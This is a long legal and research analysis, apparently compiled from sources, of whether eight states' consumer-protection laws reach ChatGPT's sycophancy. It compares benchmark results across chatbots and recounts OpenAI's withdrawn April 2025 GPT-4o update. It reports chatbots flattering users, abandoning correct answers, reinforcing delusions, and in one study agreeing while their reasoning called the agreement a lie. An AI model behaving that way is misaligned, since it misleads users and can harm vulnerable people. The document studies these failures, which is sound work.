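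Engaging in any of the listed practices violates Idaho's law only if the seller knows, or "in the exercise of due care" should know, that it is doing so. A company that makes a false statement despite taking reasonable care has therefore not broken Idaho's law, though it might have broken Arizona's.

Idaho may be the easier state in which to sue over silence. The act doesn't mention omissions, but the catch-all is broad enough to include them. The legislature also told courts to give "great weight" to the FTC's interpretations, under which a misleading omission is deception. On that reading, Labrador could win by showing that OpenAI should have known its silence was misleading, without proving that it wanted anyone to rely on that silence. OpenAI can reply that the legislature would have named omissions, as Arizona's did, if it had meant to ban them.

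Idaho has no general ban on unfair practices, so a state lawyer with a claim about harm instead of deception would probably allege unconscionability. The factors for deciding what is unconscionable resemble those in Kansas, but an Idaho judge also considers whether a pattern of sales conduct would "outrage or offend the public conscience".

### The eight statutes compared

Iowa's wording is a particular problem for a claim about concealment. When Iowa's attorney general seeks repayment or a court order, she usually doesn't have to prove reliance, damages, intent to deceive or the seller's knowledge that a statement was false. But the Iowa Legislature's *Theft, Fraud, and Related Offenses* (2026) excludes omission cases from that rule, so OpenAI can argue that she must prove all of these things if her case is that the company hid ChatGPT's sycophancy. She can answer that another part of the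 same statute makes an omission unlawful whether or not it misled or damaged anyone. OpenAI's argument would be weaker against a claim based on something the company said.

Iowa's definition of deception is more helpful to her, because the Iowa Legislature defines it as conduct with a "tendency or capacity to mislead a substantial number of consumers". Only the attorney general can enforce that statute, according to the treatise chapter *Iowa*. Private plaintiffs sue under a separate chapter of the Iowa Code, which requires conduct that is "likely to mislead" (Iowa Legislature, 2026), and that is harder to prove.

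The Kansas act, in the 2018 text that LegalFix reproduces, bans the "willful" omission of a material fact, as well as willful exaggeration or ambiguity about one. An omission is willful, in the ordinary sense of the word, if the company chose to stay silent, so Kobach may need evidence of that choice, while Labrador needs only evidence of carelessness. The act doesn't tell judges to follow the FTC, but they may do so anyway, according to the chapter *Kansas*.

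| State | Main statute | Names omissions? | Covers unfairness? | State of mind | Maximum civil penalty per violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona | Consumer Fraud Act, A.R.S. 44-1522 | Yes | Yes | Intent that others rely, for omissions; knew or should have known, for penalties | $10,000 |
| Arkansas | Deceptive Trade Practices Act, Ark. Code 4-88-101 and following | Yes | Only if unconscionable | Intent that others rely, for omissions; knowledge, for some listed practices | $10,000 |
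| Idaho | Consumer Protection Act, Idaho Code 48-603 | No, but has a catch-all for deception | Only listed practices, including unconscionable ones | Knew or should have known | $5,000 |
| Iowa | Consumer fraud statute, Iowa Code 714.16 | Yes | Yes | Intent that others rely, for omissions | $40,000 |
| Kansas | Consumer Protection Act, K.S.A. 50-626 and 50-627 | Yes | Only if unconscionable | Willfulness, for omissions; knew or had reason to know, for unconscionability | $10,000 |
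| Montana | Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Act, Mont. Code 30-14-103 | No | Yes | None for a violation; willfulness, for penalties | $10,000 |
| Nebraska | Consumer Protection Act, Neb. Rev. Stat. 59-1602 | No | Yes | None stated | $2,000 |
| West Virginia | Consumer Credit and Protection Act, W. Va. Code 46A-6-104 | Yes | Yes | Intent that others rely, for omissions; repeated and willful violations, for penalties | $5,000 |

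The rows for Arkansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia describe those states' acts as they stood before 2026, so they are worth checking against the current codes, especially the penalty figures.

The penalty ceilings are also hard to compare because states count violations differently. Iowa doesn't count a course of conduct as several violations merely because the company repeated it to more than one person. Kansas sets its ceiling in *50-636. Civil penalties* (Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes) and counts a continuing practice not tied to a specific transaction as a new violation every day (FindLaw, *§ 50-636. Civil penalties*). A Kansas court can also add up to $10,000 for each violation against a "protected consumer" (Kansas Legislature, *50-677. Same; enhanced civil penalty*, 2024).

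### Three invented chatbots

A company that advertises its chatbot as "always honest" makes a misrepresentation if the chatbot praises bad work and gives up correct answers when users object. All eight acts can cover this. The FTC would presume that the claim is material because the company made it expressly. The company might call the slogan puffery, but "always honest" is a fairly definite claim, and a tester could measure how often the chatbot abandons a correct answer under pressure. A vaguer phrase such as "trustworthy and reliable", which the states attribute to OpenAI, is easier to defend as puffery.

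The company might also argue that "honest" means only that the chatbot doesn't invent facts. That argument would fail if a significant minority of reasonable customers took the word to include candid feedback. In Iowa, the company would have to show that it had a reasonable basis for the claim when it made it. Kansas also requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for claims about a product's characteristics. A company that had never tested its chatbot for sycophancy would struggle to meet either state's requirement.

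If the chatbot flatters just as much but the company has advertised nothing about its honesty or manner, the natural theory is deception by omission, which depends on what customers assume. The FTC treats an offer to sell a product as an implied claim that the product is fit for its purpose. A state could argue that a chatbot sold for advice is unfit if it endorses whatever the user already thinks. The company would cite Leonard Porter, the Alaskan craft case, and demand evidence that people expect candor from software, which a survey could settle.

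The state would then have to prove that OpenAI intended others to rely on the omission in Arizona or Iowa, or that the omission was willful in Kansas. Idaho's "should know" standard is easier to meet, but it applies only if the law's catch-all provision covers omissions. Arizona and Iowa could instead claim unfairness, which doesn't require a false impression, but they would have to show a substantial injury that users couldn't avoid.

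In the last case, the company states on its sign-up page, "This chatbot tends to agree with you, even when you are wrong." A deception claim is likely to fail if the notice is prominent and users see it before they start, because the company has disclosed the tendency. The FTC has held that a grocery chain's fine-print disclaimer didn't cure a misleading advertisement, since hardly anyone would read it. But it accepted a correction in the body of a contest advertisement, because people had to read the text to enter. Wording also matters, since users wouldn't learn from a notice about "a supportive tone" that the chatbot endorses mistakes. If the same company also ran the "always honest" advertisement, the sign-up notice might come too late, because the FTC can find a violation in a deceptive first contact even when the buyer learns the truth before paying.

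A clear notice also makes an unfairness claim harder to prove, because users who know about the flattery can choose another product. It would protect the company less against an unconscionability claim over users who can't act on the warning. Kansas and Idaho could argue that a delusional user can't protect his own interests, and that the company had reason to know it. A court would have to accept that delusion is similar to the infirmity and ignorance mentioned in the two states' acts.

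### Whether a free service counts

OpenAI is plainly selling a service when it sells ChatGPT subscriptions. It is less clear whether the acts cover free use of ChatGPT, because they define what they cover in commercial terms.

Idaho's definition of trade and commerce is the broadest, because it includes advertising and "distributing goods or services" without mentioning a price. OpenAI's best answer is that the act defines services as things a "seller" does for a consumer, and that the company isn't selling anything to someone who pays nothing.

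In Arizona, a sale must be "for any consideration", and consideration means whatever each side gives in exchange. The state can argue that free users give OpenAI their data and agree to its terms. It may not need a sale, since the law also covers advertisements. Those include any attempt to induce someone "to enter into any obligation", and the terms of use impose obligations.

The definition published by the Kansas Legislature requires a "disposition for value", so the same argument about data could be made there. The definition also covers a supplier's solicitation, according to Justia's *2017 Kansas Statutes* (2017).

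Iowa is the most difficult of the four, because its definition refers to a sale "for cash or on credit", and personal data is neither. Bird can reply that the Iowa Legislature wrote that "sale" *includes* such transactions, which leaves room for others, whereas in the separate chapter for private suits it wrote that "sale" *means* them. She can also rely on the word "advertisement", which Iowa defines much as Arizona does.

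All four states could also argue that the free version is a way of selling the paid one. Florida's account of how Allan Brooks came to buy a paid plan already includes facts that support this argument. It is strong for users like Brooks but weaker for someone who has used the free version for years without considering a subscription, because the state would have to connect the flattery to an attempt to sell that person something.

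## What sycophancy is, and whether ChatGPT is "uniquely" sycophantic

A consumer statute covers a chatbot's agreeableness only where it misleads or harms customers, which not every kind does. Researchers use the word sycophancy for several different behaviors, and a chatbot that does badly on one can do well on another. This complicates the states' first premise, that ChatGPT is more sycophantic than its rivals. The published comparisons don't support the stronger claim that ChatGPT is uniquely sycophantic. In a spring 2026 test about personal conflicts, ChatGPT was the most sycophantic of four consumer apps. In another 2026 test, about false beliefs, an OpenAI model gave in less often than its three commercial rivals.

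### The researchers' word and the states' word

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people insincerely to get something from them. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive from their definition. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and treats sycophancy as a pattern in what a model writes, since outsiders can rarely observe intent. Arizona's lawsuit, however, alleges intent by using the word "purposely". Tests of a chatbot's answers can help the state prove that ChatGPT is "overly agreeable", but they can't prove that OpenAI meant it to be.

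The states also use the word more broadly than some researchers do. In their December 2025 letter, the attorneys general counted fueling anger and urging impulsive actions as sycophancy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, limits sycophancy mostly to overt praise and has separate categories for harmful advice, emotional escalation and delusion reinforcement.

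Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem in current AI. Most agreed that it includes bending to a user's opinions and openly flattering the user, but they disagreed about whether it includes softened feedback, a deferential tone and avoiding criticism. If a state's case depends on those subtler behaviors, OpenAI should easily find an expert who says they aren't sycophancy.

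### Five behaviors under one name

The simplest kind of sycophancy is giving up a correct answer under pressure. Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics cure the flu, and the chatbot says no, because a virus causes it. The user replies that they have always worked for him, and the chatbot apologizes and agrees that antibiotics cure the flu. This kind is the easiest to present as misleading because the second answer is false. But the false statement is about the flu, and the statutes cover how companies sell products. A state would have to argue that OpenAI, by selling ChatGPT as a source of answers, implies that the answers don't depend on what the user wants to hear.

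In a personal conflict, there may be no fact to check. Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he read his girlfriend's messages because she had seemed distant, and asks whether he was wrong. The chatbot says he was only protecting himself. This looks safer for OpenAI than a false factual claim, because the FTC generally lets sellers express opinions. But if the girlfriend describes the same quarrel and the chatbot takes her side too, each of them has received agreement that only looks like an impartial verdict. A state could reasonably call that misleading if users take such answers as independent judgments.

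Flattery is praise for the user or the user's work. For example, a user pastes in a bakery plan that leaves out the rent, and the chatbot calls it brilliant and ready for investors. "Brilliant" is as vague as puffery, although puffery is normally a seller's praise for its own goods, not the customer's. "Ready for investors" is more definite, and the user might act on it. Kansas's rule against misleading opinions that a customer is likely to rely on would fit this example fairly well.

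A warm tone is different, because the advice can still be good. A chatbot might tell a user who has missed a tax deadline that this is stressful and very common, and that she should file this week to keep the penalty down. Only the implied concern could be false, and that would be simulated compassion rather than excessive agreement. Warmth may still be a warning sign. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warmer made them substantially more sycophantic.

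The most dangerous kind of sycophancy is reinforcing a delusion. For example, a user might write that the license plates on his street carry messages meant for him, and the chatbot might reply that he has noticed a pattern other people miss and offer to help decode it. In their letter, the attorneys general quote a real example of a chatbot assuring someone that crazy people don't ask whether they are crazy. The license-plate reply is false as well as flattering, so a state could call it deceptive. Depending on the statute, the state could also allege unfairness or unconscionability, relying on the harm the reply caused rather than its falsity.

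A company can fix one of these behaviors without fixing another. Ye and colleagues describe work by Vennemeyer and others showing that agreement and praise are separable inside a model, and that researchers can turn each up or down independently. A chatbot that has stopped praising users excessively may be just as likely as before to endorse their mistakes.

### How researchers measure it

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which the attorneys general cited in their letter, is an early demonstration of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues tested five models and described three patterns. Models changed their answers to fit what a user believed, changed their feedback on a piece of writing to fit what the user seemed to want, and repeated the user's mistakes. For factual questions, the method is to ask the same question with and without a hint of the user's opinion.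 The model's answer counts as sycophantic if the hint moves it away from the known right answer and toward that opinion.

This doesn't work for the man who read his girlfriend's messages. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring method) for cases like his. It uses the sociological idea of "face", the good image of themselves that people try to keep up in front of others. The paper defines a chatbot as socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding a correction the user needs.

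Cheng and colleagues gave eight models 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered in earlier studies. They then had GPT-4o label the answers from both the models and the people. Three human annotators checked a sample, and GPT-4o matched their majority view more than 83% of the time.

| Behavior | Models, on average | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comforting the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
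| Hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only ways to cope, not to act | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

They also used posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65%. When one man wrote that he had left his trash hanging on a tree branch because the park had no bins, GPT-4o commended his intention to clean up.

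These results support the states' claim that ChatGPT is "overly agreeable", if people are the right comparison. They weaken any claim that ChatGPT is unique, because all eight models, which came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, scored above people on all four behaviors in the table. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a similar pattern in eleven models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

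Human responses may be the wrong baseline, though. Meng, a critic of the later study quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), objected that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people really treat each other, and that people flatter too. Reddit commenters are strangers who never have to see the poster again, and a friend might be about as gentle as the chatbot. Some of what ELEPHANT counts as sycophancy, such as hedged language, is often just politeness.

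### The ChatGPT of spring 2025

If any OpenAI model was more sycophantic than its rivals, it was most likely the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. But none of these comparisons tests that update against another company's chatbot. Cheng and colleagues included GPT-4o among their eight models but didn't single out the withdrawn version. The withdrawal is useful to the states because it shows that the update fell short of what OpenAI would accept, but it doesn't show that the update was more sycophantic than Google's or Anthropic's chatbots.

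For other versions of GPT-4o, the ranking depended on the test. Fanous and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers when users disputed them, and ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model they tested, ahead of GPT-4o. On ELEPHANT, Gemini was the least sycophantic. Both results could be right, since Fanous and colleagues tested factual questions and ELEPHANT tested personal advice. Lawyers for either side could cite whichever test supports their case.

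There is better evidence that OpenAI's models changed. Kirgis and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on the ChatGPT website that ordinary customers use. They took fourteen opening messages involving conspiracy theories, mania or psychosis, and pseudo-science from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench. Kimi K2, another company's model, then played the user for 20 turns. Two research assistants graded every ChatGPT reply, rating the strength of each instance of a behavior from 1 to 3.

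GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behavior per reply as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice together. On sycophancy alone, the average fell from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5, but GPT-5 was still more likely to flatter the user than to push back. So the product improved in the summer of 2025, but OpenAI couldn't fairly have said the problem was gone.

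The audit has limits. It used only fourteen conversations per version, the user was simulated, and the two graders agreed only moderately about individual replies. Kirgis and colleagues also ran at least part of it in October 2025, months after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, so the GPT-4o they tested isn't the version that caused the scandal.

They also found that GPT-5's behavior changed while its name stayed the same, which should worry both sides. Tested through the API, which lets developers use OpenAI's models without the ChatGPT app, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good in August 2025. By October the proportions had reversed. A state that wants to prove what ChatGPT was like on a particular date will therefore need test results or internal records from around that date, not just the model's name.

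### The comparisons of 2026

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) provides the best evidence for the states. Between 30 April and 18 May 2026, Klem and Peters tested four chatbots in their consumer apps, using Reddit posts from ELEPHANT. Testing the apps is closer to what a consumer case needs than the usual method of testing models through the API.

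For three of the behaviors, the researchers used 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and GPT-4o again did the scoring. For the fourth, they used 1,000 pairs of posts, with each pair describing one quarrel from both sides. The chatbot only had to say whether the writer of each post was in the wrong. If it cleared both writers, it had sided with whoever was asking.

| Behavior in the consumer app | ChatGPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
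| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validating the user | 96.4% | 92.7% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Softening criticism | 92.3% | 64.3% | 45.9% | 60.6% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 92.7% | 59.9% | 63.1% | 58.9% |
| Siding with both parties | 44.6% | 38.3% | 43.0% | 20.9% |
| All four together | 81.6% | 63.8% | 60.5% | 57.4% |

ChatGPT scored highest on every measure. Its lead was large on softened criticism and on accepting the user's framing, where it was almost 30 percentage points above the next chatbot. The four chatbots were close together on validation, and ChatGPT was barely ahead of DeepSeek on siding with both parties.

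ChatGPT's large leads are also on the measures with the least reliable scoring. Klem and Peters had two people check 100 of the answers. Where the two agreed, they judged that the chatbot had accepted the user's framing in 30% of cases, while GPT-4o put the figure at 52%. For softened criticism, the figures were 20% and 39%. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too high. ChatGPT's lead may well survive better scoring, because GPT-4o would have to overcount much more for ChatGPT than for other chatbots to create a 30-point gap. But an expert witness for OpenAI would challenge the scoring first.

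The researchers didn't need a judge to tell whether a model sided with both parties, because they only had to compare two one-word answers. On this measure, ChatGPT appears to be one of three models with similar scores, with Gemini well below them.

The results also differ through the API, where DeepSeek was the most sycophantic overall, at 68.3%, and OpenAI's model scored 63.6%. OpenAI's model sided with both parties in 20.4% of quarrels through the API and 44.6% in the app. Klem and Peters suggest that companies' instructions to their consumer apps may add warmth, but their test can't identify the cause. The app results are the ones that matter for a consumer claim, because OpenAI's customers use the app.

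Tests of whether chatbots stick to the facts produce a different ranking. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who firmly believes something false and keeps arguing for it, one sentence at a time, for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the chatbot stated the false belief as true. They also ran the test with questions that rest on a stereotype.

| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns, false belief | Within 25 turns, false belief | Within 25 turns, stereotype |
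| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 51% | 97% | 62% |

OpenAI's model was the most resistant in both scenarios, even though Tang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, which could have favored Claude. They also tested small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two chat-trained versions of Olmo 3 collapsed on 88% and 90% of the false beliefs, but they had a shorter memory of the conversation, so the comparison is rough. GPT-5.6 Terra's collapse rate was still 65%, meaning it ended up asserting the falsehood in about two conversations out of three. Few users argue a point for 25 turns, but those who do may include the people the states worry about most, such as Allan Brooks, who spent over 300 hours talking to ChatGPT.

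Tang and colleagues also studied models whose written reasoning they could read, and found that the reasoning still contained the right answer in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analyzed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, gave in to a user who insisted that traffic lights weigh cars, even though its reasoning had already identified agreement as a lie. Such evidence would help a state show that an agreeable answer was a pretense rather than an honest mistake, but it would help against OpenAI only if records of ChatGPT's own reasoning showed the same thing.

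The ranking varies even among tests of pushback. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 240 short moral stories. After the model gave its verdict, a simulated user either stated the opposite view or merely questioned the verdict. The researchers compared the result with the same conversation without the user's objection, to avoid mistaking random wavering for sycophancy.

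When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than it did without the objection, the largest increase among the ten models in the main analysis. When the user only mildly questioned the verdict, GPT-5 mini's increase was 4.7 points, and the largest increases were for two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (21.7 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (15.2 points). The models' rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, so an OpenAI model can rank first or near the bottom depending on how the user phrases the disagreement. GPT-5 mini is also a smaller model than the ones OpenAI promotes, and Huang and Zhang tested it through the API, so its result is weak evidence about the ChatGPT app.

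### The product on sale in October 2026

None of these comparisons covers the ChatGPT app as it was when the states sued. On 5 May 2026, midway through Klem and Peters's test, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5 as the app's default model, and the researchers had to select the old model themselves to finish. Their result applies to a version of the app that many people used that spring, but by October that version was at least one default model out of date.

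Tang and colleagues tested a newer OpenAI model, and Huang and Zhang included an even newer one, GPT-6 Astra. But API results don't reliably predict how a model will behave in the app. GPT-5.3 was more sycophantic in the app, while Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more sycophantic through the API. The newer models could be better or worse in the app than these tests suggest.

The states have a partial answer, because they refer to "some of OpenAI's models" and can base claims on what the company sold in the past. They would then have to argue their case separately for each version. The evidence that ChatGPT was too agreeable is good for GPT-4o in 2025 and for the app in spring 2026. Only the spring 2026 app has been compared directly with rival apps, and that comparison covers only personal conflicts.

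### How agreeable an assistant should be

There is no agreed standard for how much an assistant should agree with its users. A model that never changed its answers would do very well on a simple test of pushback but be a terrible assistant. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic questions, an objection often led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo the sum and correct its mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually just accepted the objection, and when the user stated an opinion, it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones. A test that counts only changed answers would classify both models as sycophantic.

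Users don't object to all sycophancy, either. Rehani, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked people to rate chatbots' replies and found that they tended to like an excited tone but not an obsequious one. Some of the qualities that made a chatbot seem empathetic also made it seem sycophantic. OpenAI can argue that customers want some of what the states call excessive, and no benchmark can determine how much is too much.

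The states would do better to rely on behavior that is wrong by any standard. One example is giving up a correct fact, although OpenAI's models compare well with their rivals on this. Another is telling both sides of a quarrel that they are right. A state could present Klem and Peters's figure of 44.6% to a jury without having to defend Reddit's standards of behavior. But the test allowed only a one-word verdict on each person, and each side told the story differently, so OpenAI could argue that in ordinary use ChatGPT could have said both had a point.

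## Whether OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable by design

Arizona's word "purposely" is the hardest part of the sycophancy claim to prove. The best public evidence of OpenAI's intentions is its own account of an update to GPT-4o that it released and withdrew within a week in April 2025. The account describes a mistake, but it also shows that people at OpenAI already knew about the risk, which could be enough under some of the statutes.

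According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states offer the sycophancy of some ChatGPT models as part of their evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users. But ordinary training can make a chatbot sycophantic without anyone intending it, so the behavior is not strong evidence of OpenAI's motive.

### How training on preferences produces agreement

A chatbot starts as a model that predicts text. Its developers then show it examples of good replies. After that, they usually train it on people's preferences in three steps.

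1. People compare two answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer.
2. Engineers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score (its "reward"). They adjust it until its scores predict which answers people pick.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the engineers' software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

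The usual formula for the second step turns a difference in reward into a probability. If d is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, then

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where e is about 2.718. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance.

Suppose a user says something false, and the chatbot can either agree or correct him. Before preference training, it agrees 20% of the time. The people comparing answers slightly prefer agreement, choosing it 55% of the time. To predict those choices, the reward model has to score agreement about 0.2 higher than correction.

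*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized version of the third step. Training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the chances so they add up to 100%. The number β measures how hard training pushes the chatbot toward high rewards. In this example, training has the following effect.

| Strength of training (β) | How often the chatbot agrees with the false statement |
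| --- | --- |
| 0 (no preference training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

Nobody in the example wanted a sycophantic chatbot. The raters were almost evenly split, and the engineers only asked for answers that people like. By the same arithmetic, if the raters had preferred correction by 55% to 45%, training at a strength of 5 would have cut the agreement rate from 20% to about 8%. The result also depends on the starting rate. A chatbot that agreed only 1% of the time before training would still agree less than 3% of the time after it.

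So a lot depends on whether people prefer answers that agree with them, and the evidence is mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. A match with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But people also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

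Researchers at Meta have since narrowed that finding. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. In three sets of preference data, they found that the preferred answer was more agreeable than its competitor more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

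The method of collecting feedback seemed to matter a lot. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, people preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers. In Community Alignment, a dataset that researchers built to study diverse values across five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 2.3 points.

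Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models, not OpenAI's. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. On the rest, corrections generally scored higher. The researchers also conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote a message rates the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that shares it. They haven't tested this, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button collects that kind of rating.

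### The April 2025 update

In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two public accounts, describes this as one of several changes involving user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT use stored information about a user. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company also acknowledged that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers.

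Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on prepared test questions, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users then tried it and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge its behavior, said this one "felt" slightly off. No tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and some researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but the company hadn't made that research part of its launch process. It therefore had to weigh encouraging numbers against the unease of a few experts. It launched the GPT-4o update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

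The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published the shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while trying to improve ChatGPT's default personality, and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, train the model away from sycophancy and let users choose among several personalities.

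In the longer account, OpenAI promised to change how it approves a launch by testing for sycophancy, giving its expert testers more say and adding a trial phase for volunteers. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior or personality, even if trial users liked the model.

Both accounts come from OpenAI, which had an obvious reason to describe a mistake rather than a plan. It also called its diagnosis an "early assessment". But it volunteered some damaging facts, including the earlier discussions and the testers' doubts, which makes its account more believable. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the longer post to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". The quick withdrawal is also consistent with a mistake, since a company that wanted an overly agreeable chatbot had little reason to remove one that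 its trial users liked, although public complaints gave OpenAI another reason to withdraw it.

The attorneys general called sycophancy unintended in their December 2025 letter, but they apparently took that description from OpenAI, because their wording almost exactly matches the company's account of the April update. The letter is therefore weaker evidence against them than it would be if they had investigated the question themselves.

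### What "by design" can mean

OpenAI can make ChatGPT agreeable without writing a rule that tells it to agree with people. Its engineers choose the reward signals, how much each one counts, whose feedback to collect and what to test before a launch. OpenAI wrote that its choice and weighting of reward signals "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training". In that sense, OpenAI designed ChatGPT's manner, whether or not it liked the result.

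People who sue OpenAI over their own injuries often blame its design choices. In a complaint for Jacob Lee Irwin, a Wisconsin man, Tech Justice Law (2025) calls his injuries "the predictable result of Defendants' deliberate design choices" and denies that they were a glitch. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes a suit by a woman named Chesterton, who calls what happened to her "the foreseeable result of design choices". She lists ChatGPT's memory and sycophantic replies among the features that she says OpenAI engineered. Both plaintiffs allege that the choices were deliberate but describe the harm only as predictable or foreseeable, which can be enough in a product liability case.

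Arizona goes further, alleging that OpenAI "purposely" made ChatGPT agreeable.

- **Intended feature:** The owner adds the salt because he wants customers to buy more drinks.
- **Foreseen side effect:** He switches to a cheaper stock to save money, knowing that it will make the soup salty.
- **Unforeseen side effect:** He serves the recipe that his tasters liked best and doesn't notice how salty it is.
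- **Known fault left in place:** Customers complain about the salt, and he goes on serving the soup.

American courts often treat a result as intended if the person wanted it or knew that it was practically certain to follow. An owner who knows that the new stock will ruin the soup could therefore have intended to ruin it, even though he only wanted to save money. He probably didn't intend it if he knew only that some stocks are salty.

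OpenAI has admitted part of what Arizona alleges. It wrote in its first account that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be supportive, among other things, and that supportiveness could have "unintended side effects". But Arizona's phrase is "overly agreeable", and a company can design a chatbot to be supportive without wanting it to agree too much.

### What the evidence supports, period by period

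For the period before April 2025, the evidence best supports the view that OpenAI foresaw sycophancy as a risk. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o, and in 2023 Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in models including two older ones from OpenAI. OpenAI also explicitly discouraged the behavior in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act. That is evidence that OpenAI officially didn't want sycophancy but knew its models were capable of it. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, an article by a critic, notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for some time and that the April update made this much worse. The public record doesn't show how sycophantic OpenAI believed the earlier versions to be.

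The April update looks like a side effect that OpenAI failed to foresee but should have. By its own account, OpenAI chose a model that people liked, and they may have liked it partly because it agreed with them. But OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a danger, had no launch test for it and overrode experts who sensed that something was wrong. This is good evidence of carelessness, but not evidence that OpenAI wanted the flattery or was practically certain it would follow.

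After the withdrawal, OpenAI could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem. It called the version it restored "more balanced", but that version may still have been sycophantic. Allan Brooks's three-week delusion took place in May. GPT-4o was still available on ChatGPT's website that autumn, when Kirgis and colleagues found it more sycophantic than GPT-5. The evidence for this period best supports the conclusion that OpenAI knew about the fault, reduced it in its newer model and left it in place in its older one.

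OpenAI can answer that it was fixing the fault and that companies don't have to withdraw every imperfect product. The strength of that answer depends on its own testing. It had promised to test for sycophancy before launches, so it should have results for the models it released after May 2025. If the results were bad and it launched anyway, the states have evidence that it tolerated the fault. If it never ran the tests, it will struggle to argue that it couldn't have known.

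The evidence from spring 2026 is harder to interpret. Klem and Peters suspected that OpenAI's instructions to the ChatGPT app might explain why its model was more sycophantic there than through the API. If they were right, the states should ask for those instructions. Because someone at OpenAI wrote them, they could be far more direct evidence of intent than a reward model's scores.

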